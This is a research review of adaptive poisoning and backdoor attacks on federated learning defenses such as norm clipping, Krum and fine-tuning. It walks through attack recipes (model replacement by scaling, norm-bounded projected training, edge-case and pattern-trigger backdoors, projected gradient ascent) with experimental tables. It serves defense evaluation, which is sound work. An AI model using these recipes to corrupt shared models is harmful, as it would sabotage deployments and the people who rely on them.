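# Adaptive attacks on trust-scoring, clustering and norm-bounding defenses in federated learning

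## Federated learning, its malicious clients and what makes an attack adaptive

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread over many phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the shared model, called the global model, to the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and returns only the resulting change. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for data that people would rather not upload, such as photos and typed messages. Google later used it for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, and WeBank used it to predict credit risk, as Cao, Fang and colleagues note in *FLTrust* (2020).

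The server cannot see the clients' data or watch their training, so it has no direct way to check that a client did honest work. An attacker who controls some clients, known as "Byzantine" clients, can make them send any numbers. Researchers have developed rules that screen or limit what clients send, and then attacks that pass those rules. Anyone choosing a defense needs to know how much protection it still provides against those attacks.

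### One round of averaging, and how one client can take it over

In each round of McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, federated averaging, the server picks a random set of clients and sends them the global model. Each one runs some passes of gradient descent on its own data. The server then averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more data. An update is the difference between a client's trained model and the global model, written as one long list of numbers. With $G$ for the global model, $u_i$ for the update of client $i$, and $m$ clients holding equal amounts of data,

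$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i .$$

Real models have millions of parameters, but two are enough to show the weakness. Let the global model be $(2, 1)$ and four honest clients send the updates $(0.4, 0.2)$, $(0.2, 0.4)$, $(0.3, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.3)$. Adding their average, $(0.3, 0.3)$, gives the new global model $(2.3, 1.3)$.

Now suppose an attacker owns the fourth client and wants the global model to become $(0, 3)$. Sending the difference from the current global model, $(-2, 2)$, would look honest, but averaging divides it by four and the server ends up at about $(1.7, 1.7)$. So the attacker multiplies the update by four and sends $(-8, 8)$. The server then lands on $(0.225, 3.225)$, which is nearly the attacker's model. The remaining $(0.225, 0.225)$ is the contribution of the three honest clients. An attacker who also knew their updates could subtract their sum,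 send $(-8.9, 7.1)$, and hit $(0, 3)$ exactly.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this model replacement. In their version the server multiplies the sum of the updates by $\eta/n$, where $n$ is the number of all clients and $\eta$ a learning rate, so the attacker's multiplier is $n/\eta$. An attacker who knows neither number can raise the multiplier each round and watch the effect on the global model. Late in training the attacker does not need to subtract the honest updates, because by then they mostly cancel one another. The paper's test used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients and ten sampled per round. One malicious client in one round planted hidden behavior that worked almost 100% of the time immediately afterwards, without reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

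Two measurements describe how such an update differs from honest ones. Its length, or norm, is

$$\|u\| = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_d^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. The cosine similarity of two updates,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u_1v_1 + \dots + u_dv_d}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

runs from $-1$ (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). In the example the honest updates have norms of 0.42 to 0.45 and the malicious one has a norm of 11.3. The first two honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other; the malicious update has a similarity of 0 with the honest average. Multiplying by four raised the attacker's norm from 2.8 to 11.3 and left its cosine similarity where it was.

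### What the attacker wants and what it controls

An untargeted attack aims to lower the global model's main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen wrong answer on chosen inputs without lowering main-task accuracy. For instance, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained models to label cars with racing stripes as birds. Backdoor accuracy, the share of the chosen inputs that receive the attacker's answer, measures the success of a backdoor attack.

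Researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are harder to notice. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, regard untargeted attacks as easier to detect because they lower overall performance. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, reply in effect that an operator has nothing to compare with, so if the model could have reached 85% and an attacker holds it at 80%, the operator will take 80% for the best available. That seems right for small drops, but a collapse to 30% would be hard to miss.

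Attackers also differ in what they can control. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data, and the client's software then computes the update normally. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. Model poisoning is much stronger, partly because an update computed from data cannot take arbitrary values. On CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a model-poisoning attacker with 1% of all clients reached the same backdoor accuracy as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. The gap for word prediction is also large, but the paper gives two figures for the number of clients data poisoning needs. The introduction says 400 of about 80,000, while the results say 2.5%, or about 2,000. However, model poisoning requires the attacker to break into the device, not just feed it bad examples.

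### What a server can measure

A single client needs a long update to replace the global model in one round, so some defenses set a length limit and shrink any update that exceeds it (norm clipping). With a limit of 0.5 in the example, the malicious client could move the global model by at most 0.125 per round toward a target 2.83 away, so reaching it would take at least 23 rounds even if the honest clients never pulled the model back. Clipping doesn't restrict an update's direction, so an attacker who is selected often can still push the model steadily the wrong way.

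Other defenses compare the direction of each client's update with a trusted reference. The server keeps a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, computes its own update from it, and weights each client by the cosine similarity between the two updates (a trust score). Since cosine similarity ignores length, the server has to control length separately. The main objection to these defenses is that they need a root dataset. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *SpectralKrum* that a server working with phones often has no labeled data, and that collecting some undercuts the privacy motive for federated learning.

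A third family of defenses needs no outside reference. These defenses compare the clients' updates with one another, for example by clustering them and dropping the outliers. They assume that honest clients form a majority and send similar updates. Krum, an early rule of this kind, sums the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbors and keeps only the update with the smallest sum.

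Checks on direction and position require the server to see each update separately. Many systems prevent that with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result. Sun and colleagues note that the server could still enforce a length limit under such a protocol if each client proved cryptographically that its update was short enough, though doing this efficiently was an open problem when they wrote.

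### What an attacker may know

Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave an early general recipe for getting past a check. The attacker trains its model on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on both ordinary and backdoor inputs, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ measures how abnormal the model looks to the server's detector, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Putting the server's own test into the second term makes the attack adaptive: the attacker builds it with knowledge of the specific defense and constrains it to pass. A defense-agnostic attack does without that knowledge. It may still succeed, and Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, found that updates crafted against one aggregation rule (the server's method of combining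 updates) could also damage others, to varying degrees.

The aggregation rule is the easiest information for an attacker to obtain. Fang and colleagues note that a provider may publish it for transparency. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume the attacker knows it, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

An attacker that knows the rule may not know its parameters. Sun and colleagues deliberately give their attacker the advantage of knowing the exact clipping limit, which is plausible when the limit is fixed. Some servers instead set the limit each round to the median norm of the updates they have just received, so an attacker can know it only as well as it knows the honest updates.

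To know all the honest updates, an attacker must read the data and models on every client, including those it has not compromised. Fang and colleagues grant that this has "limited applicability in practice" and use it to estimate an upper bound on the threat. A more realistic attacker estimates the honest updates from the clients it controls. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), it computes clean updates on those clients and averages them. This assumes that the compromised clients can communicate with each other. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) drops that assumption, and each infected device works alone with its own data and the sequence of global models it has received.

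The server's reference is the best protected item. The root dataset never leaves the server, so an attacker would have to compromise the server to know the reference exactly, and Cao and colleagues' threat model rules that out. Approximating the reference is easier. A root dataset is useful only if it resembles the clients' data overall, so an update computed from ordinary clean data on the attacker's own clients probably points in a similar direction.

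A defense that holds against a well-optimized attack with full knowledge should also hold against attackers who know less. If it fails only against attackers with full knowledge, it may still be good enough for a deployment where no attacker can have that knowledge.

### Why honest updates disagree

A defining feature of McMahan and colleagues' setting is that one user's data does not represent the whole population. Such data is usually called non-IID, where IID stands for "independent and identically distributed". A client whose photographs are all ships and trucks computes an update that helps with ships and trucks, which may not resemble the update of a client with cats and dogs. Experimenters simulate this by dividing each class of a benchmark among clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A smaller value of the distribution's parameter (also written $\alpha$)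 makes the split more uneven. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 0.9, while Tripathi and colleagues used 0.1, at which some clients may have no examples of some classes.

Differences between honest clients' data can mislead a defense that looks for outliers even when there is no attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example. If about half the clients hold the value $+1$ and half hold $-1$, the true mean is near 0, but a rule that looks for the most typical client returns $+1$ or $-1$. The paper also describes two experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with every client taking part in every round. The first had 20 clients, no attacker and a dataset in which some digits were much rarer than others. The second had balanced data and 25 clients, five of which were malicious and ran a "mimic" attack,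 all copying the update of one honest client. No filter can pick out the copies as abnormal, because each is identical to an honest update.

| Accuracy on MNIST (%) | No attacker, IID | No attacker, non-IID | Mimic attack, IID | Mimic attack, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
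| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The two rules that choose a typical value lost a lot of accuracy on non-IID data. Centered clipping, which limits each update's distance from a reference point and then averages the updates, lost almost none.

Karimireddy and colleagues also put a bound on the problem. Let $\delta$ be the malicious fraction (the share of clients that the attacker controls), $\rho^2$ a bound on the expected squared distance between two honest updates, $\bar u$ the honest average and $\hat u$ the output of the rule. The best guarantee available, up to the constant $c$, is

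$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat u - \bar u\|^2 \le c\,\delta\rho^2 .$$

An attacker has more room when honest clients' updates vary more, and better filtering of the same updates cannot remove that room. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes, from the attacker's side, how a similarity gap among honest clients makes malicious updates increasingly hard to tell from honest ones.

### Margin, and what a reported result depends on

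The margin of a defense is how much better the defended model does than an undefended one under the strongest adaptive attack tested, provided the defense doesn't lower main-task accuracy too much when there is no attack. The margin is the difference in main-task accuracy for an untargeted attack and the drop in backdoor accuracy for a backdoor attack.

A defense's margin over plain averaging can be negative. Under the mimic attack on non-IID data, Krum finished 55 points below plain averaging. That gap overstates averaging's advantage, because an attacker facing plain averaging would send one scaled update instead of using mimicry.

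The assumed fraction of malicious clients needs the most care. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that studies of untargeted attacks typically assumed 20% to 50%, and argue that in systems with thousands to billions of devices 0.01% is realistic for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. Controlling a quarter of a keyboard app's billion installations would take 250 million phones, which would cost over $6 billion at their price of about $25 a phone. The 0.01% and 0.1% figures come from surveys and discussion among experts, not from a count of compromised devices, and Mouri and colleagues think ordinary malware could reach a significant share of clients without the attacker having to coordinate the phones. In a federation of 20 hospitals, however, a single malicious participant is 5% of the clients.

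The proportion of malicious clients can also vary from round to round. Sun and colleagues sampled 30 of 3,383 clients per round. With 3.3% of all clients malicious, a round contains one attacker on average, but under random sampling about 36% of rounds contain none and some contain several. Many experiments avoid this variation by fixing the schedule, for example with one attacker in every round. Sun and colleagues found fixed schedules slightly more favorable to the attacker than random sampling.

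Attacks can also be one-shot or continuous. A one-shot attack replaces the model once, near the end of training, and the backdoor then fades as honest clients keep training. A continuous attack submits smaller poisoned updates over many rounds. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls one-shot attacks less realistic. Bagdasaryan and colleagues would answer that deployed models keep training after they converge, so an attacker can wait until it is selected.

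The dataset and the accuracy without attack also matter. A plain average gets 98.8% on MNIST. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' test on non-IID CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, it got 86.6%, and norm clipping matched it. Krum reached 46.9%, so it would have to prevent a loss of about 40 points of accuracy under attack before a server gained anything by using it.

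## Norm clipping against backdoors trained to stay under the limit

Under norm clipping with a limit $M$, the server replaces each update $u$ with

$$\mathrm{clip}(u)=\frac{u}{\max(1,\ \|u\|/M)} .$$

If $u$ is within the limit, the denominator is 1 and $u$ is unchanged. Otherwise the server divides $u$ by $\|u\|/M$, which reduces its norm to exactly $M$. A server could instead discard updates longer than $M$. Sun and colleagues treat the two rules as equivalent because an attacker who knows $M$ will never send a longer update.

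### The attacker's budget

Suppose the server averages $n$ updates in a round and $f$ of them come from malicious clients. The length of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the lengths, so the malicious part of the average satisfies

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}}\mathrm{clip}(u_i)\Big\| \le \frac{fM}{n}.$$

The attacker reaches this bound when all $f$ clients send the same update at full length.

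Suppose two of 20 clients are malicious and the norm limit is 5. Each malicious client sends the update $(6, 8)$, which has norm 10, and the server halves it to $(3, 4)$. When the server averages all 20 updates, the two malicious ones move the global model by $(6, 8)/20 = (0.3, 0.4)$, a distance of 0.5, or $2 \times 5/20$. If the attacker's target model is 4 units away, the two clients need at least eight rounds to reach it on their own.

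Honest clients move the model too. If each of them pushes back against the attacker's direction by an average distance $r$, the attacker gains ground only when

$$fM > (n-f)\,r .$$

In the example, that means $r$ below about 0.56. In this rough model, which treats the backdoor as one fixed direction, the server picks $M$, and the attacker can raise $f$ by compromising more clients or lower $r$ by choosing a backdoor that conflicts little with honest clients' data.

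Under random sampling, $f/n$ averages the malicious fraction of all clients, so the average budget per round is that fraction times $M$, however many clients the server samples. Sun and colleagues suggest that a realistic phone deployment has ten million clients or more, and Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% a realistic malicious fraction for model poisoning. With that fraction and $M = 3$, the attacker moves the model by 0.0003 in an average round. Moving it a distance of 2 would take more than 6,600 rounds, even if honest clients' updates did nothing to counteract the attack.

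### Training a backdoor inside the limit

The norm-bounded attack of Sun and colleagues looks for a backdoor that works at the distance from the global model that clipping permits. If an attacker instead trained a backdoored model without a limit and sent the scaled-up difference, the server would clip it. The global model would then move only a short way toward the backdoored one, where the backdoor might not work at all. The norm-bounded attack uses a multiplier $\beta$ to cancel averaging. When all clients have equal amounts of data and the server learning rate is 1, $\beta$ is the number of clients in the round.

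1. Starting from the global model $G$, the attacker trains for a few epochs on ordinary examples mixed with backdoor examples.
2. It measures how far the result lies from $G$. If the distance exceeds $M/\beta$, it moves the model back along the straight line toward $G$ until the distance is exactly $M/\beta$. This step is the projection.
3. It repeats both steps several times, each time continuing from the projected model.
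4. It multiplies the final difference from $G$ by $\beta$ and sends the result.

The norm of that update is at most $M$, so clipping does not change it. Averaging divides it by $\beta$ again, and the global model ends up close to the one the attacker trained, provided the honest updates are small. The radius $M/\beta$ is the budget $fM/n$ with $f = 1$.

The test used EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits sorted by writer, with 30 clients sampled per round. The backdoor made the model classify 7s written by 30 chosen people, about 300 images, as 1s. It was supposed to leave the classification of other people's 7s unchanged. Honest clients could hold correctly labeled copies of the targeted images. One attacker took part in every round, which corresponds to attackers making up 3.3% of all clients. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had norms below 2.

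| Limit $M$ | Distance one attacker can move the model per round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | Backdoor largely stopped, main-task accuracy almost unchanged |
| 5 | 0.17 | Backdoor not stopped by clipping alone |
| 10 | 0.33 | Backdoor succeeds |

At a limit of 5, adding a little random Gaussian noise to every parameter suppressed the backdoor further and slightly lowered main-task accuracy. The paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance of this noise, but a figure caption gives it as the standard deviation. At a limit of 10, the attack's success depended mostly on the number of attackers and dropped once fewer than 1% of all clients were malicious. Targeting more writers also made the backdoor harder to plant.

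The useful limits in this test were in a narrow band just above the norms of honest updates, and the paper gives no method for finding them. Sun and colleagues also doubted that their attack was the strongest possible. They suggested that an attacker could directly craft the worst update within the limit, or plan across several rounds.

### Backdoors on inputs that honest clients rarely hold

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) instead changes which inputs the backdoor targets. It uses edge cases, which are inputs that a good model would normally classify correctly but that rarely occur in the clients' data. Its CIFAR-10 backdoor labels photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Its digit backdoor labels 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as 1s, and its sentiment backdoor labels positive tweets about the film director Yorgos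 Lanthimos as negative.

An update's norm measures how far the parameters moved, not which inputs now get a different answer. Clipping stops a backdoor on common inputs, such as 7s, largely because honest clients have many correctly labeled examples, and their training pushes the model back each round. If no honest client has images of Southwest planes, almost nothing counteracts a backdoor on them. In that case, $r$ in the inequality above is close to zero, and the backdoor can build up over enough rounds even under a tiny norm limit.

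Rare inputs may also need a shorter update to begin with. Wang and colleagues proved a theorem linking backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. If changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ are enough to fool a model on every input in a set $D$, then altering the weights $W$ of a single layer can plant a backdoor on those inputs, with

$$\|W - W'\| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D|}}{\rho},$$

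where $W'$ are the altered weights and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's inputs across all the data. Fewer backdoor examples mean a smaller change. A matching lower bound grows as a backdoor input gets closer to an ordinary one, because the layer then has to give different outputs for nearly identical inputs. Edge cases avoid that cost. The proof needs the layer to be at least as wide as the number of examples, however, which rules out most practical networks, so it explains the effect better than it predicts the size of a real update.

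In the experiments, the attacker mixed rare images with ordinary ones and trained in one of three ways. The simplest was data poisoning. The second projected the model back into a ball around the global model, and the third also scaled up the result, much as in Sun and colleagues' attack. The CIFAR-10 test had 200 clients with non-IID data, ten of them per round. A single attacker took part in every tenth round, so 1% of updates were malicious. It had 784 training images of Southwest planes, made by rotating 196 photographs. The server clipped updates to a norm of 2, so the attacker could move the model by at most 0.2 in a round where it took part, or 0.02 per round on average.

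Both kinds of projected training got the backdoor past clipping on CIFAR-10, on digits and on tweets. Clipping slowed data poisoning but did not stop it. The digit result most directly challenges the finding by Sun and colleagues that their backdoor failed when an attacker could move the model by only 0.1 in a round. With 30 clients per round and a limit of 2, an attacker in the digit experiment could move the model by only 0.067, yet the backdoor still succeeded. The comparison is loose because the two groups trained different networks.

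Another of their experiments tests this explanation. When honest clients held half of the rare images, correctly labeled, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong, and it weakened further when they held 90%. Honest examples of the target therefore help erase a backdoor. Krum discards the clients who could supply them, whereas clipping lets those clients contribute. When images of Southwest planes were spread over the attacker and ten honest clients, Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven.

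### Common and rare targets under the same limit

Sun and colleagues had found that clipping worked, while Wang and colleagues had found that it didn't. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) tested common and rare backdoor targets in the same setup. They used 3,383 clients with 30 per round for digits, and 100 clients with 40 per round for CIFAR-10. The common targets were ordinary 7s (to be read as 1s) and green cars (as birds). The rare ones were European-style 7s and Southwest planes.

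Attacks built for a server that clips include projected training, Anticipate, and Neurotoxin, which avoids parameters that honest clients often change. Projected training optimizes the model only as it stands before other clients' updates arrive. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) introduced Anticipate to fix this weakness. The attacker uses its own clean data to imitate a group of honest clients and simulates several rounds of federated averaging locally (nine for CIFAR-10). It then adjusts its update so that the backdoor still works in the simulated global models from those later rounds.

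Clipping worked on common targets. Without a limit, a single malicious client selected once could plant the backdoor by scaling its update 30-fold for digits or 100-fold for CIFAR-10. A limit of 4 for digits and 5 for CIFAR-10 stopped all three attacks. An attacker present in every round was harder to stop. Without clipping, it kept backdoor accuracy above 95% on digits and above 80% on CIFAR-10. Limits of 1 for digits and 5 for CIFAR-10 stopped all three attacks with almost no loss of main-task accuracy, and their backdoor accuracy differed by less than ten points. The attacks' results diverged only when the limit was too loose, at 10 for digits and 30 for CIFAR-10. Limits of 0.1 for digits and 1 for CIFAR-10 were too tight and slowed the honest clients' training.

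Honest updates shrink as training converges, so a fixed limit becomes looser relative to them. Lycklama and colleagues therefore preferred a limit of 1.5 times the round's median norm. The median tolerates false reports from up to half the clients. In their runs, the limit ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 for CIFAR-10.

That rule also puts numbers on the inequality for resistance. With one malicious client among 30 sampled, the honest clients win if each pushes back by more than about 5% of a typical norm, which is easy when they all hold ordinary 7s. With eight malicious clients among 30, they must push back by about 55%. The experiments showed the same trend. On digits, backdoor accuracy for the common target stayed near zero with up to 6.6% of the sampled clients malicious and passed 50% at 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, it was low with up to 5% malicious and passed 50% when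 half were malicious. In these cases, plain data poisoning did almost as well as model poisoning, so clipping had removed most of the advantage of sending arbitrary updates.

The median-based limit did not stop backdoors on rare targets when the attacker took part in every round. Backdoor accuracy on these targets reached 50% after 75 rounds for digits and after 500 rounds for CIFAR-10, while on common targets it stayed below 10% throughout. An attacker selected only once still failed under the limit. Without a limit, a backdoor planted in a single round lasted at least 200 rounds on digits if its targets were rare, but nearly vanished within a few rounds if they were common.

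A small pattern of pixels can turn a common input into a rare one. Lycklama and colleagues added such a pattern to the common inputs they targeted, and backdoor accuracy under the norm limit rose by more than 85% for digits and 25% for CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues needed naturally rare images, but an attacker who can alter the inputs it later wants misclassified needs only a pattern that honest data never contains.

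Lycklama and colleagues still recommend clipping. They argue that an attacker can easily be selected once, but that being selected round after round would take control of more than 1% of all clients, or hundreds of thousands of devices in a large deployment. They also solved the practical problem, left open by Sun and colleagues, of enforcing the limit under secure aggregation. In their protocol, each client uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the server that its encrypted update respects the limit without revealing the update.

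The weak point of that argument is the number of rounds an attacker needs. Wen and colleagues let their attacker control one of the ten clients in each of 100 rounds, chosen at random from the first 500 (50 rounds for Reddit). That is 2% of the updates in the attack window, or 1% for Reddit. The server selects each of the 100 CIFAR-10 clients in a tenth of the rounds, so an attacker would need to control about two of them to get that many chances. The CIFAR-10 backdoor was a stamped pattern, the Reddit backdoor was a trigger phrase after which the model should suggest a chosen word, and the Sentiment140 backdoor used the mislabeled Lanthimos tweets. The server clipped updates throughout. The comparison attack trained a backdoored model without accounting for later rounds and scaled it to the limit.

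| Backdoor accuracy (%), averaged over the rounds after the last attack | Comparison attack | Anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 47.6 | 73.8 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 59.4 | 80.6 |
| Reddit, next-word prediction | 11.0 | 31.3 |
| Sentiment140, tweets | 26.9 | 29.9 |

Main-task accuracy was about the same under both attacks. Anticipate weakened as the number of clients per round grew, and with more than 20 it needed more than 100 attack rounds. Wen and colleagues conclude that clipping is necessary against extreme updates but that servers should add other defenses. However, 2% of all clients is 200 times the fraction that Shejwalkar and colleagues think realistic for model poisoning. The experiment therefore does not undermine the argument for clipping in a keyboard app, but in a federation of a few dozen organizations, one malicious member already exceeds 2%.

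### One malicious client among 20, in every round

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a federation of about that size in *Hammer and Anvil*. Twenty clients trained on CIFAR-10 images split evenly at random, and every client took part in every round. One, two, four or eight clients (5% to 40%) were malicious. The attacker knew the defense and its parameters, and saw every honest update before sending its own. The backdoor trigger was either a stamped pixel pattern or a faint image blended into the whole picture.

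The attacker wants the largest update in the direction of the backdoor that the defense still accepts. Against Krum, it needs the honest updates to work out how large that can be. It averages the malicious updates into $w_m$ and the honest ones into $w_b$, and sends

$$w_m' = \alpha\,w_m + (1-\alpha)\,w_b ,$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that $w_m'$ lies close enough to the honest updates for Krum to select it. In the run with one malicious client, $\alpha$ stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 and Krum picked the malicious update every round.

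The attack on clipping is much simpler. The attacker scales its update to the limit and sends it. It does not use the honest updates, so this result does not depend on the strong assumption about what the attacker can see. The attacker needs only the limit, which is easy to get. In Lycklama and colleagues' setup, honest clients must know the limit to clip their own updates, so malicious clients know it too. If the limit is based on the median, an attacker could probably estimate it closely by training honestly on its own data and measuring the norm of the update.

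The results below are for the pixel pattern, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy, with main-task accuracy in parentheses. "Fine-tuning" means the server retrained the finished model on 2,000 clean images.

| Malicious clients of 20 | No defense | Clipping | Clipping, then fine-tuning | Krum | Krum, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 (83.0) | 90.5 (87.9) | 17.3 (84.2) | 96.9 (80.2) | 11.7 (76.2) |
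| 2 | 99.9 (82.9) | 99.9 (87.7) | 40.3 (84.0) | 99.5 (78.0) | 10.9 (75.1) |
| 4 | 100.0 (83.0) | 100.0 (87.6) | 67.9 (83.5) | 100.0 (76.2) | 19.1 (74.9) |
| 8 | 100.0 (84.6) | 100.0 (86.3) | 84.0 (84.0) | 100.0 (79.9) | 36.3 (76.0) |

Clipping alone has a margin of nine points against one malicious client and none against two. Tightening the limit doesn't help much. With eight malicious clients, the backdoor succeeded at every limit Fenaux and colleagues tried, and the strictest limits delayed it but reduced main-task accuracy by up to 20 points. Two conditions favor the attacker here, and both are plausible in a small consortium. Malicious clients have a 5% share in every round, which is well above what Lycklama and colleagues expect in a phone deployment, and the backdoor uses a stamped pattern, which honest data does nothing to correct.

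### Whether the combined defense held

Fenaux and colleagues combine a defense against large malicious updates with one against small ones, and call the result Krum<sup>+</sup>. During training, Krum rejects updates that stray far from the rest. Afterwards, the server fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset, raising and lowering the learning rate in cycles and limiting the size of each gradient step. The idea is that a backdoor weak enough to get past Krum will also be weak enough for fine-tuning to remove.

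Norm clipping kept backdoor accuracy below 50%, the paper's threshold for a successful attack, in all eight configurations with 2,000 clean images. The highest backdoor accuracy was 36.3%, with eight malicious clients and the pixel pattern. The defense also held with data divided unevenly among clients, using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, and on MNIST.

The paper reports an accuracy loss of at most about four points, but this is relative to Krum without fine-tuning, which had already lost accuracy. Compared with the undefended model, Krum with fine-tuning loses between 7 and 12 points of main-task accuracy across the two triggers. With one malicious client, clipping followed by fine-tuning looks like the better trade-off. Its backdoor accuracy is 17.3%, compared with 11.7% for Krum with fine-tuning, but its main-task accuracy is eight points higher. Its protection weakens quickly as the number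 of malicious clients grows, and with four it fails by the 50% standard.

Krum<sup>+</sup> depends heavily on clean data. With 500 clean images instead of 2,000, it still kept backdoor accuracy below 27%, but main-task accuracy dropped to between 57% and 64%. A server with no labeled data cannot use the method, and Tripathi and colleagues raise the same objection to trust scores.

Krum blocks backdoors above some strength, and fine-tuning removes those below some other strength. The claim that the combination "must succeed against any attack" given the right parameters assumes that these two ranges overlap, so that no backdoor survives. Fenaux and colleagues do not prove this, and the experiments can only show that none of the tested attacks exploited a gap between the ranges.

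Fenaux and colleagues also adapted their attacks more closely to Krum than to fine-tuning. The attacker sends the strongest backdoor that Krum will accept, because a stronger backdoor should be harder to remove, but doesn't train it to survive retraining. Forget-Me-Not, an earlier attack from centralized training, does aim to survive retraining. When they ran it against fine-tuning without Krum, backdoor accuracy fell from 95.5% to 35.7%, even with eight malicious clients. An obvious next attack, which they don't report testing, would aim both to pass Krum and to survive fine-tuning. The attacker would simulate the server's fine-tuning in its own training, as Anticipate simulates the honest clients.

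## Norm clipping against attackers who only want to ruin accuracy

A backdoor gets past norm clipping most easily when honest clients have no data that contradicts it. An attacker who wants to lower main-task accuracy doesn't have this advantage, because every honest client is training on the main task. Their updates all counteract the attack, so the resistance $r$ in the inequality $fM > (n-f)\,r$ is large. Clipping should therefore work better against untargeted attacks than against backdoors on rare inputs. Published results support this when very few clients are malicious, but at around 10% malicious clients, the outcome depends heavily on the task and the clipping limit.

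### Raising the loss, then rescaling

Ordinary training moves a model's parameters against the gradient of the loss, so that errors shrink. Shejwalkar and colleagues built an attack, projected gradient ascent, that trains in the opposite direction:

1. Starting from the global model $G$, a malicious client takes many small steps along the gradient of the loss on clean data. Each step makes the model worse at the ordinary task. The result is a model $G'$.
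2. The client computes the difference $G' - G$.
3. It rescales the difference to exactly the server's limit $M$ and sends

$$u = M\,\frac{G'-G}{\|G'-G\|}.$$

All malicious clients in the round send the same update $u$, which has norm $M$. Clipping doesn't change it, so together they contribute $fM/n$ to the average, the most that clipping allows. The attacker needs to know $M$, but needs clean data only from the devices it controls. Against other aggregation rules, the attacker tries a range of multiples of the update and keeps the one that moves the server's output furthest from the honest average. Against plain averaging, it can multiply the update by a factor like $10^{20}$.

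Sun and colleagues' backdoor attack had to project repeatedly because the backdoor had to work in a model very close to the global one. Projected gradient ascent rescales the update only once, at the end. This probably weakens the attack only slightly, since even a short step in a direction that raises the loss does some harm.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also designed a data-poisoning version, which gives the compromised clients a large amount of mislabeled data. More of this data produces a longer update with a higher loss on honest data. Clipping removes the extra length but leaves the direction. The attack hurt accuracy under clipping only when about 10% of all clients were malicious.

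### Results at small malicious fractions

The tests used three datasets, all unevenly divided among clients. FEMNIST, which contains handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes, had 34,000 clients, with 50 sampled per round. CIFAR-10 had 1,000 clients, and Purchase, a set of shoppers' records in 100 classes, had 5,000, with 25 sampled per round for both. Malicious fractions are shares of all clients. The figures below are for plain averaging, at the fractions that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

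| Main-task accuracy with plain averaging (%) | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The FEMNIST row comes from the paper's introduction. In the results section, accuracy instead falls from 82.3% by about 2 points under model poisoning and about 5 points under data poisoning.

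With clipping, no attack at these malicious fractions reduced accuracy by more than one point on any dataset. Against model poisoning, clipping therefore preserves about 3 points more accuracy than plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and, according to the introduction, 8 or more on the other two datasets. Clipping did not reduce ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it kept the accuracy loss from attacks below one point even when the malicious fraction rose to 1%.

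If 0.01% of clients are malicious, they would send only about 2.5 of the 25,000 updates in the FEMNIST run, which had 500 rounds of 50 updates each.

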